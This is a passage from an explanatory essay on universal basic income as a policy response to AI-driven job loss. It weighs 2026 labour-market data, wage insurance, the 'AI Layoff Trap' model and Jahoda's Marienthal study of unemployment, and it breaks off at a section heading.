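# Universal basic income as a response to AI-driven job loss: the arguments, public opinion and the worry about dependence

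## What is a universal basic income, and what job loss is it meant to answer?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no work requirement and no means test (a check on whether someone is poor enough to qualify). Philosophers, economists and anti-poverty campaigners have argued for versions of it for more than two centuries, mostly for reasons unrelated to machines. In the 2020s, some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) also began to support it. They reason that most adults live on wages, that AI may come to do much of the work that earns those wages, and that people who cannot find paid work will still need money.

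### The payment and its relatives

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international charity, defines a basic income as a "periodic cash payment unconditionally delivered to all on an individual basis" on its website, beside Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). The payments keep coming, and recipients can spend the money on anything, which rules out food vouchers. Each person gets their own payment, even if they have a well-paid spouse. Billionaires get it too, though the tax system can take it back from them. Nobody has to work, look for work or study in return. *Radical Proposal* (2021), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), treats the American stimulus cheques of the COVID-19 pandemic as a type of UBI, but they don't meet BIEN's definition because they came only three times and people on higher incomes got less.

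The definition of a UBI doesn't specify an amount, so paying everyone $50 or $5,000 a month would qualify. One supporter may have in mind a small supplement to earnings, and another a full replacement for them.

A *guaranteed income* is regular, unconditional cash for a selected group, usually people on low incomes. Most "UBI pilots" are tests of guaranteed income. The Stanford Basic Income Lab has counted 163 pilot programmes in the United States, 41 of them active (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*). One small scheme instead selects workers who lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, are sending 25 to 50 of these workers $1,000 a month for a year, according to a 2026 opinion piece on BIEN's website.

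A *negative income tax* is a payment that is largest at zero income and shrinks as earnings rise. With a guarantee *G* and a withdrawal rate *t*, someone who earns *y* receives *G* − *ty* until that reaches zero. If the guarantee is $12,000 a year and the rate is 50%, a person with no earnings gets $12,000, a person who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and the payment stops at earnings of $24,000. A UBI of $12,000 with a 50% tax on earnings would leave the second person with the same income, because they would receive $12,000 and pay $5,000 in tax. The practical difference is timing. Under a negative income tax, the government has to know what people earn before it can pay them, which is a problem for anyone who has just lost their earnings.

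A *job guarantee* is a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it and cannot find it, so it replaces the job as well as the wage. A *public wealth fund* is a publicly owned pool of investments whose returns can go to citizens as a dividend. It is more a way to fund a UBI than an alternative to it, since the dividend can itself be a small basic income. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly oil dividend since 1982.

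Economists expect unconditional money to change how much people work. The *income effect* is the part of that change caused by having more money while the wage stays the same. Someone with an extra $1,000 a month may turn down a weekend shift because they need the pay less. A negative income tax adds a second reason to work less, since each extra dollar of earnings in the example above reduces the payment by fifty cents. With a UBI, the second reason comes from whatever tax funds it.

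### From the 1960s to Andrew Yang

The link between basic income and automation dates from the 1960s. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that computers joined to automatic machinery would soon produce goods with almost no human labour. They argued that if jobs could no longer distribute income, the government should provide an adequate income as a right. The economist Milton Friedman had proposed a negative income tax in 1962 for different reasons, mainly to replace a patchwork of welfare programmes. In 1966 a national commission on automation rejected the committee's diagnosis. It concluded that weak demand explained most of the unemployment, and that technology removed particular jobs but not the need for work. It still recommended a floor under family incomes. Unemployment fell below 4% that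 year and concern about automation faded, although a version of guaranteed income came close to passing Congress under President Nixon.

It returned in the 2010s with machine learning. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2020, told voters that new technology, including AI, would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, funded by a value-added tax (a tax on the value that each firm in a supply chain adds). Many long-standing supporters of basic income disliked this framing. In the opinion piece for BIEN, the writer recalls thinking that Yang was too early, and that a forecast about robots distracted from the better argument that people need security and bargaining power in any economy. Yang's 12-year period ends in the early 2030s, and so far nothing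 close to a third of jobs has been lost.

### Who proposes it for AI, and in what words

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the most carefully conditional version. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says governments should first measure displacement properly, then try to slow it with wage insurance (which compensates people who have to take lower-paid jobs), tax incentives for employers who keep staff, training grants and better job matching. Amodei expects long-term income support for a significant fraction of the workforce, through "mechanisms such as universal basic income", to become necessary only if displacement turns out to be large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. The essay calls lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous.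 Fortune (2026) reported that in the same week President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", without saying in what form.

Elon Musk expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years. He speaks of a "universal high income" in a world with no poverty and no need to save, but Rogelberg notes that he has said little else about how it would work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who helped finance cash trials, no longer thinks fixed payments alone are enough.

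Jason Stockwood, then Britain's investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that government would have to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away", with "some sort of UBI" and a lifelong learning mechanism so that people could retrain. This is much more modest than Musk's version, because it is money to live on between jobs. It would not be universal if it went only to workers in the declining industries.

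### What the labour market shows in late 2026

US employment does not appear to be collapsing. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0% because the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by about 178,000. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, while analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, less than inflation of 3.7%. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job have one.

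The unemployment rate does not show why people are out of work. It also leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for a job, such as a graduate who gives up and goes back to college. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. AI displacement could account for some of that decline, but so could retirement or lower immigration.

The clearest change has been in hiring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 over four weeks, the lowest on record. In September, employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of payrolls, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4%. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market and expect it to last another year before AI displacement begins to affect it more.

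Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about an eighth of the layoffs American employers make in an ordinary month. The count could be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that never appear and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high because it relies on employers' own explanations, and an executive who wants to cut costs has good reason to describe the cuts as modernisation. Using a model meant to get round these problems, Goldman estimated in June that AI was causing a net loss of roughly 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. Over a year, that comes to less than a tenth of one percent of all American jobs. By contrast, construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, although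 those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a similar monthly tally of announced cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 75,321 for November, up 71% from October, and 692,510 for the year so far, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, and for 142,393 since January, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an account of the same release on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The AI figure was 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October. AI's usefulness did not fall that much between those months, so the series mostly tracks what employers choose to announce, and when. Some announcements also cover cuts planned years ahead, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%, which runs to 2030.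 Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed out that the companies now citing AI include insurers and makers of consumer products, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

If the harm comes through hiring, layoff counts won't measure it. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and it barely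 moved elsewhere.

This estimate includes people whom layoff counts miss, but it depends on where one draws the trend line and does not show what caused the gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The decline also starts about five months after the release of ChatGPT, too early for many firms to have reorganised around it, so AI may well have widened a gap that began for other reasons.

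The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It matters to the debate about who gains from AI because it can fall even when everyone keeps their job, if profits grow faster than pay. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. A second official series, which covers businesses outside farming, was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two series measure different things, so the gap between these figures does not show a fall.

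Most of the decline in labor's share of income came before generative AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000 on the business series. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it between 54% and 57% for most of the years since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). AI could have contributed to the last percentage point or two, as much by raising the profits of chip and software companies as by eliminating jobs. The series cannot separate these two effects from each other, or from the effects of trade, weaker unions or less competition between firms.

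### Is mass unemployment more than conjecture?

In an April 2026 article (*Debatable*, 2026), Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that AI is displacing some tasks and suppressing entry-level hiring in some industries, but he rejects the inference that mass unemployment and extremely high national income will follow. Anthropic's own early research found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, only slower hiring of younger workers. Bourne concludes that a basic income would be a very expensive answer to something that has not happened. Unemployment was 4.3% when the article appeared and has fallen since.

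Bourne's theoretical argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is worse at everything still has something worth doing. Suppose an hour of computing time yields 20 market reports or 4 lesson plans, and an hour of a person's time yields one of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only one. As long as computing time is limited, total output is highest when the person plans lessons and the AI writes reports.

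Comparative advantage is a good argument against the prediction that people will have nothing useful left to do, but a poor one against the prediction that many of them will earn too little to live on. In the same example, the AI can write a lesson plan in 15 minutes. If computing time costs $8 an hour, no school has reason to pay more than $2 for the plan, so a person who takes an hour to write one can earn only $2 for that hour.

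Others doubt the forecast on practical grounds. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects workers to do more checking and supervision as a job's core tasks shrink, so that the job changes but survives. Amodei, who warned in May 2025 of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years, has since allowed for a similar outcome, in which AI automates 90% of a job and people do the remaining 10%.

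Bourne is right that nobody has yet shown mass unemployment or anything near it. How reassuring that is depends on when displacement happens. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, and finds that automation does little damage in a healthy economy and speeds up in slumps. The share of Americans in routine work, such as clerical and machine-operating jobs, fell in each of four downturns (the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020) and never recovered. If AI follows that pattern, job figures would look calm before a recession, as they do in 2026, and the next recession will be a much better test of AI's effect on employment.

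### Three cases

"AI-driven job loss" covers several quite different futures, and a basic income would do a different job in each. Three cases are enough to keep them apart:

1. **Temporary displacement.** AI removes jobs, the economy creates others, and workers move across after a gap.
2. **Lasting wage decline.** Most people still work, but AI permanently lowers what many of them can earn.
3. **Near-full automation.** Machines do almost all paid work more cheaply than people can, and most people cannot live by selling their labour.

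They could also arrive one after another. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes Anthropic's own three levels of disruption for the American job market.

If displacement is temporary, a basic income would support workers until they find new jobs. The consultancy McKinsey broadly expects this case. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that roughly 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and around 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Finding new work already seems to be getting harder. Displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over fare worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026),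 in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Stockwood's soft landing is meant for this kind of job loss. Unemployment insurance and retraining grants also address it, and are far cheaper because they go only to people who need the help. A UBI would also pay workers who are never displaced, about ten in eleven even at the top of Goldman's range.

If someone's wage is permanently lower, a basic income has to supplement it indefinitely. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, find an early sign of such a decline. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people in them actually used Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year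 across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The method assumes that wages in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is a strong assumption for the years after the pandemic, when pay at the bottom moved sharply for other reasons. But if the finding holds, unemployment insurance would not help these workers, because they have not lost their jobs. A negative income tax would help them in much the same way as a UBI. The income effect, meaning that people may work less when they receive the payment, also matters most in this case, because the economy still needs those hours of work.

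If nearly all work were automated, the payment would become most people's main income. Musk describes this future, and it is the extreme version of the one Amodei wants governments to prepare for. Yang's $1,000 a month would not be enough, since it is about a fifth of what a typical full-time American worker earns. Wages and benefits still make up roughly half of national income. If they stopped, nearly all national income would go to the owners of the machines unless a tax, a fund or some other claim redirected it. The income effect, in which people work less because they receive the payment, would hardly matter because nobody would need their labor. Recipients would have almost nothing else to live on, so the terms of the payment would be very important.

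## Why pay everyone rather than only those who lose their jobs?

Unless AI takes most jobs, a UBI would mainly pay people who haven't lost a job. Supporters give several reasons for paying them too. Some are good, but others are stronger arguments for a better unemployment benefit than for a payment to everyone.

### Proving that AI took the job

A benefit for people who lose work to AI needs a way to identify them. The United States faced a similar problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme dating from 1962 that offered training, longer unemployment benefits and sometimes a wage top-up to people who lost their jobs because of international trade. Government investigators decided, case by case, whether trade was the cause. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, measured the programme's effects by using the near-random assignment of cases to investigators,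 some of whom approved more readily than others. Whether workers got help therefore depended partly on which investigator handled their case.

Deciding who qualifies would be harder for AI than for trade. Trade statistics can show that imports doubled before a factory closed, but an employer whose marketing department shrinks from twelve people to eight may not know whether the cause was AI, a bad year or a new manager. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect this to be a serious administrative problem. They also doubt that it would be fair to help people who lose jobs to AI but not people who lose them to older software or foreign competition.

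However, ordinary unemployment insurance mostly avoids the problem of proving that AI caused a job loss, because laid-off workers don't have to show why their employer cut the job. The difficulty of proving the cause is a good reason not to create a benefit only for people who lose their jobs to AI, but it's a weak reason to pay people who still have jobs.

Support is harder to target at people who have never been hired. Unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so a graduate who can't find a first job cannot claim it. Many gig and informal workers are not covered either. The exclusion of first-time jobseekers matters a lot if AI reduces employment mainly by reducing hiring, as the American data for 2026 suggest. The think tank Equitable Growth includes new entrants among the people who need support while they look for work. A government could pay first-time jobseekers an allowance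 without paying everyone, but it would probably want to exclude those with other income, which would require a means test.

### Means tests

Means-tested benefits miss some of the people they are meant for. People have to know the benefit exists, fill in forms and report their income, and some find the process humiliating. The US tax authority estimates that about one in five workers who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a wage top-up for low earners, do not claim it. A payment that goes to everyone automatically misses far fewer people.

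Means tests also penalise earnings, as a negative income tax does. If earning an extra dollar cuts a worker's benefit by 50 cents and adds 20 cents in tax, the worker keeps 30 cents. The taxes that fund a UBI reduce the reward for work too. Compared with a steep means test, a UBI usually lets people near the bottom of the income scale keep more of each extra dollar they earn, while everyone above them keeps less, which may be a better arrangement.

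Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, objects that governments should avoid sending money to the same people they collect it from, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. But as the negative income tax example showed, a scheme with large taxes and payments can leave everyone with the same income, and the same reward for earning another dollar, as a scheme with small ones. The objection is stronger if taxes are expensive to collect or easy to avoid.

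Acemoglu has a better objection to plans that abolish other benefits to pay for a UBI. He calls this a "terrible idea" because a seriously ill person could lose care so that a billionaire gets a cheque. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein that supports this worry. Compared with existing programmes, a UBI would direct much more of the money to childless, working-age people without disabilities, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones. Adding a UBI to existing benefits would avoid this but would cost much more.

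### Refusing a bad job

A worker with some other income can turn down a job with low pay or a bullying manager. Unemployment insurance offers a little of this freedom, but it runs out. People who simply quit usually cannot claim it, but they would receive a UBI.

There is evidence that income support lets people hold out for better jobs. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages when their benefits are about to run out. Economists usually see the longer search as a drawback of generous benefits because it delays the return to work. Supporters of basic income see the freedom to wait as the point of the policy. Both can be right, because the extra time sometimes leads to a better job and sometimes only prolongs unemployment.

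Few people living alone could quit a job and live for long on a basic income of $12,000 a year, though, since even $15,000 would be slightly below the US poverty line for a single person. Being able to refuse a job also helps only if the employer needs a person. A hospital that can't find cleaners may have to raise wages, but a firm that can buy the same work from an AI system for $2 will let the applicant leave. If a basic income makes people hold out for higher pay, it could make AI more attractive to employers.

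### Spending power

Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, has argued for more than 15 years that an automated economy still needs customers. He told Quartz that it doesn't matter if machines make everything, "but people have to have money to buy it", and he proposes a UBI to provide that money. Dynan and colleagues share the concern. They point out that if the gains from AI go to wealthy owners, who save much of their income, demand could fall short of what the economy can produce even outside recessions.

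Ford is right that someone has to give consumers purchasing power, but that doesn't settle who should receive the money. A flat payment is a problem because, by his own account, AI threatens well-paid professionals, and the top 10% of American earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in mid-2025. An accountant who loses a large salary and gains $10,000 will still cancel large purchases, such as a new kitchen. Money sent only to people who have lost income would replace more of the lost spending per dollar.

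### A share in what everyone made

AI companies train their models on vast amounts of text, images and computer code that other people produced. Some argue that the profits therefore belong partly to everyone, and that a UBI would pay people their share. Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in 1797, when he proposed a lump sum for every citizen, funded by a tax on inherited land. He reasoned that nobody made the earth, so those who own it owe something to those who don't.

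The argument that everyone is a kind of shareholder supports universality more directly than the others do. Shareholders get dividends whether or not they need them, so billionaires would be paid too. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone losing a job.

The argument that everyone is owed a dividend because the public contributed the training data has some gaps. Some people wrote thousands of pages of documentation and others wrote nothing, which might justify royalties for the writers but not a payment to everyone. A supporter can reply that nobody can trace most contributions, and that each writer was building on earlier ones anyway. But drug companies and film studios also build on shared knowledge, and it is unclear why only AI companies should pay. The contributors also live all over the world, so a dividend for Americans alone would leave out many of them. Finally, engineers, chips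 and electricity also produce the profits, and nobody has a good way to work out what fraction comes from the training data. The argument therefore establishes at most that the public has some claim, which could be worth $50 a year or $5,000.

### What $12,000 would do for someone who earned $90,000

The main argument for paying only those who lose their jobs is that the same budget can give each of them much more. In one scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any one time. Giving each of them $60,000 a year would cost $180 billion. Giving everyone in the country $12,000 a year would cost more than twenty times as much, a little over $4 trillion before taxes recovered any of it, and each displaced worker would get a fifth of the amount.

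Consider a 52-year-old who loses a job that paid $90,000, spends six months out of work and then takes one that pays $60,000. American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Wage insurance under TAA covered up to half of the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, for workers aged 50 and over, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Leaving out the caps:

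| Period | Earnings lost | Unemployment and wage insurance | $12,000 basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months without work | $45,000 | $22,500 | $6,000 |
| Next two years, at $60,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Each later year, at $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

Over the first two and a half years, insurance replaces half of the lost earnings and the basic income replaces 29%, but then the insurance stops. If the worker never gets back to earning $90,000, the basic income will have paid more in total by a little over four years after the layoff. If they never find another job, wage insurance pays nothing, and the basic income overtakes unemployment insurance in just under two years. The graduate with no work history gets nothing from either kind of insurance.

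The table overstates what insurance currently pays. Half of this worker's wage is $865 a week, but a state that capped the benefit at $460 would pay out about $12,000 over the 26 weeks, the same as a year of basic income. TAA also limited the total wage payment and the salary a worker could earn in the new job, so it would have given this worker less than the formula suggests, or nothing. Congress let the programme lapse, so people who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim. But someone on $90,000 would probably have been paying extra tax towards the UBI before the layoff.

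### Have wage insurance and retraining worked?

The evidence for wage insurance is encouraging but narrow. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) linked Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions to census records of workers and employers, and compared people on either side of the qualifying age of 50. People who lose a job at 49 are much like those who lose one at 50, so a difference in how they fare afterwards is probably due to the insurance. Those who qualified were more likely to be in work soon afterwards and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. Hyman and colleagues also estimate that the programme pays for itself, even on conservative assumptions.

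One worry was that a subsidy for lower pay would push people into poor jobs and keep them there. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, found that wage insurance and TAA's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If the insurance had trapped people, one would expect them to do worse than those who got training. But these workers were around 50 and had lost their jobs to trade. The policy also works by getting people into vacancies sooner, so it can't help much where there are none.

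Retraining has a more uneven record. Dynan and colleagues quote a review by Lawrence Katz and others that calls the results of US government programmes "mixed", with few large and lasting gains in earnings. The exceptions, which produced substantial and lasting gains, are programmes built around local industries that are hiring. They screen applicants, teach skills for a particular occupation and help with problems outside the classroom. However, a programme that picks promising applicants may do less for those it turns away.

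Later results from the TAA investigator study showed that training and the support that came with it raised earnings over the following decade, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. The study attributes this to technology continually changing which skills employers wanted. If so, faster change would make the benefits of each round of retraining fade sooner.

Solon and Gramm go further in an opinion piece for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, arguing that past efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the people making them and raised costs for everyone else. The wage insurance results are hard to reconcile with such a general claim. The United States has also never put much effort into helping these workers. Relative to the size of its economy, it spends less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies on training and employment services. Third Way, a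 centre-left think tank, wants federal wage insurance and a national minimum unemployment benefit that expands automatically when layoffs rise.

Workers who lose their jobs can still suffer lasting harm. When American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the operators tended to be in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. Regions that lost factories to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally recovered their employment, but almost entirely because new workers, rather than the laid-off ones, took the new jobs.

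### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models whether firms would replace too many workers with AI and whether a basic income would change that. It treats Ford's point about customers as a problem of incentives.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers. A task costs $100 if a person does it and $60 if AI does, so automating it saves *s* = $40. The worker who loses the task recovers a quarter of the pay from a new job or benefits and loses the other $75. The worker would have spent 80% of that $75 on the ten firms' products, so each automated task reduces their combined sales by $60. In general, the loss in sales is *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *w* is the wage, *η* is the share of the wage the worker recovers and *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products.

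The ten firms divide the market equally, so the firm that automates bears only $6 of the $60 in lost sales. It saves $40 and comes out $34 ahead, while its rivals lose $54 between them. Every other firm faces the same choice and also automates. Once all ten have automated everything, each has saved $40 per task and lost $60 in sales, so the owners are $20 per task worse off and the workers have lost their wages too.

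Firms have reason to lay off workers even if they understand this. A firm that keeps its workers still loses sales because of other firms' layoffs, and it also gives up the savings from cutting jobs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by laying off workers whatever the others do, although all would do better if none did. A promise not to lay off workers would be worthless unless it could be enforced.

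In the fuller version, each additional task is harder to automate than the last, with the difficulty rising at a rate *k*. Firms acting separately automate a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of their tasks, where *N* is the number of firms. Firms acting together would automate (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of firms.

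A UBI would not change a firm's decision to automate. Everyone receives it, employed or not, so it raises sales by the same amount however much the firms automate. Profits are higher and nobody is destitute, but automating one more task still saves a firm $40 and costs it $6 in sales. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because it takes the same percentage whether or not the firm automates. A tax of $54 on each automated task would, because it charges the firm for its rivals' losses. The firm would save $40 but lose $6 in sales and pay $54 in tax, so it would keep the worker.

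If insurance raised the share of the wage that displaced workers recover from a quarter to three quarters, lost sales would fall from $60 to $20 per task. Automation would then benefit the firms as a group, and the tax needed to correct their decisions would fall to $18. The model therefore supports wage insurance as well as an automation tax. A UBI, by contrast, could make things slightly worse, because higher profits attract more firms, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

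Falk and Tsoukalas limit the result to a UBI funded from general revenue. If an automation tax paid for the UBI, firms would automate less, but because of the tax rather than the UBI. Santens (2026), a long-standing UBI advocate, backs the tax in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* but disputes what the model implies about UBI. He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a "Displacement Dividend" for workers they replace, which is itself a targeted payment.

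The model has one sector, one period and identical firms, and several things could weaken its conclusion:

- **New jobs.** If displaced workers move to equally good jobs, *η* is 1 and the excess disappears. If the new jobs are better, firms automate too little. Past displaced workers have mostly suffered lasting losses, however.
- **Other people's spending.** Owners spend some of their profits, and the $60 that a firm pays for AI is income for someone. The basic version leaves both out. Adding the owners' spending shrinks the problem, but doesn't remove it when the lost sales exceed the savings.
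- **Prices.** If AI also raises output, prices fall and each dollar buys more. The model counts dollars, so it understates what consumers gain.
- **Interest rates.** A central bank can respond to weak spending by cutting rates, and the model has no central bank.

Falk and Tsoukalas think the problem would be larger in a realistic economy, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a different model and finds that positive effects on demand offset most of the demand lost from workers exposed to automation, though concentrated share ownership limits how much of AI's profits turn into consumption. The real test of *The AI Layoff Trap* would be whether profits fall during mass layoffs, because cheaper production ought to raise them. Mass layoffs haven't happened as of 2026, so the paper describes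 a possible danger rather than the current economy.

To charge the tax of $54 per automated task, officials would also have to determine which tasks a firm has automated. Payroll and purchasing records would help, and a rough tax could still do some good, but officials would face much the same judgement that makes an unemployment benefit limited to AI job losses so difficult to run.

### Which arguments hold in which case

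If displacement is temporary, targeting is clearly better. Displaced workers need a large part of their old income for a limited time, which insurance provides and a flat payment doesn't. The layoff model and Ford's worry about spending also favour insurance here. The best remaining argument for universality is that insurance would leave out people who never got a first job, but an allowance for new jobseekers would mostly fix that.

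If the fall in wages lasts, time-limited insurance runs out while the loss continues. The arguments about means tests then matter much more, because people would face the forms and the withdrawal rates for decades. Those arguments support a simple, permanent payment, though a well-run negative income tax would do nearly as well as a UBI. A flat $12,000 would match the losses poorly. It is two and a half times the average wage loss that the Apollo study estimated for exposed workers, and most of the money would go to people with no loss. The freedom to refuse a bad job would be valuable, but only in work that AI can't do more cheaply.

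Near-full automation removes most of the case for targeting, since there is little point in paying officials to identify displaced workers when almost everyone is one. Most economists' scenarios fall far short of this. The harshest of the four that Dynan and colleagues examine reduces the number of workers by only 6%. Jean (2026), in *Universal Basic Income*, a commentary for the Canadian financial group Desjardins, notes that the case for a UBI assumes replacement jobs never arrive, which would make retraining futile. Under near-full automation, that assumption holds. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that labour income is spread fairly widely because everyone has one brain, while ownership of capital is very concentrated. They favour either giving everyone capital or paying a UBI that is funded by capital taxes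 and tied to capital income. The shared-knowledge argument applies in all three cases, but there would be far more to share under near-full automation.

Governments don't know whether jobs lost to AI will come back. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes running two schemes together: longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, and a small cash dividend for everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The dividend would do little for displaced workers at first. It would mainly ensure that the tax and payment system were already working if the jobs didn't come back.

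## Can cash replace what a job gives besides pay?

A basic income could replace some or all of a lost wage, but work also gives people a daily routine, company, a place in society and a sense of being useful. One objection to relying on a basic income is that people who lost their jobs would be worse off even if they kept receiving their full pay. This casts doubt on whether money would be enough, but it doesn't justify withholding the money, since people could lose their jobs to AI with or without a basic income.

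### Marienthal in the Depression

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Viennese social psychologist Marie Jahoda. People take jobs to earn a living, which Jahoda called the manifest benefit of work. She thought work also had five latent benefits that nobody sets out to provide: a structure for the day, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in some collective purpose. In her view, losing these explained most of unemployed people's distress.

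The theory grew out of fieldwork in Marienthal, a village about twenty miles from Vienna that had formed around a textile factory. The factory closed in 1929, and a team under Paul Lazarsfeld studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. Unemployment had hit about three quarters of families, according to *The Marienthal Study* (Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria). The researchers kept records on 478 families, collected time sheets from 80 people (Migrant Knowledge, 2020), and measured walking speeds with a stopwatch from a hidden position.

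Villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report in *Marienthal* that loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though borrowing had become free and the library had recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60% despite a cheap rate for the unemployed. The park, once the pride of the village, became overgrown with weeds. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. The researchers attributed this difference to housework, which was unpaid but still filled the women's day.

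But the villagers had lost their income as well as their work, and relief payments averaged about a quarter of normal wages. Jahoda and her colleagues sorted families into four groups, from "unbroken" to "apathetic", and the poorer families were in the worse groups. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while families in despair or apathy had 19 to 25. Many evening meals were bread and coffee, and the village wrestling team could no longer find a heavyweight, so some villagers may have walked slowly simply because they were hungry.

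The psychologist David Fryer later disagreed with Jahoda, arguing that unemployment hurts mainly because poverty stops people from planning and controlling their lives. If Fryer is right, a large enough basic income would remove most of the harm. A study of unemployed Australians partly supported both theories. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted wellbeing, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether any of these factors caused the differences in wellbeing.

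### Equal pay, with and without the work

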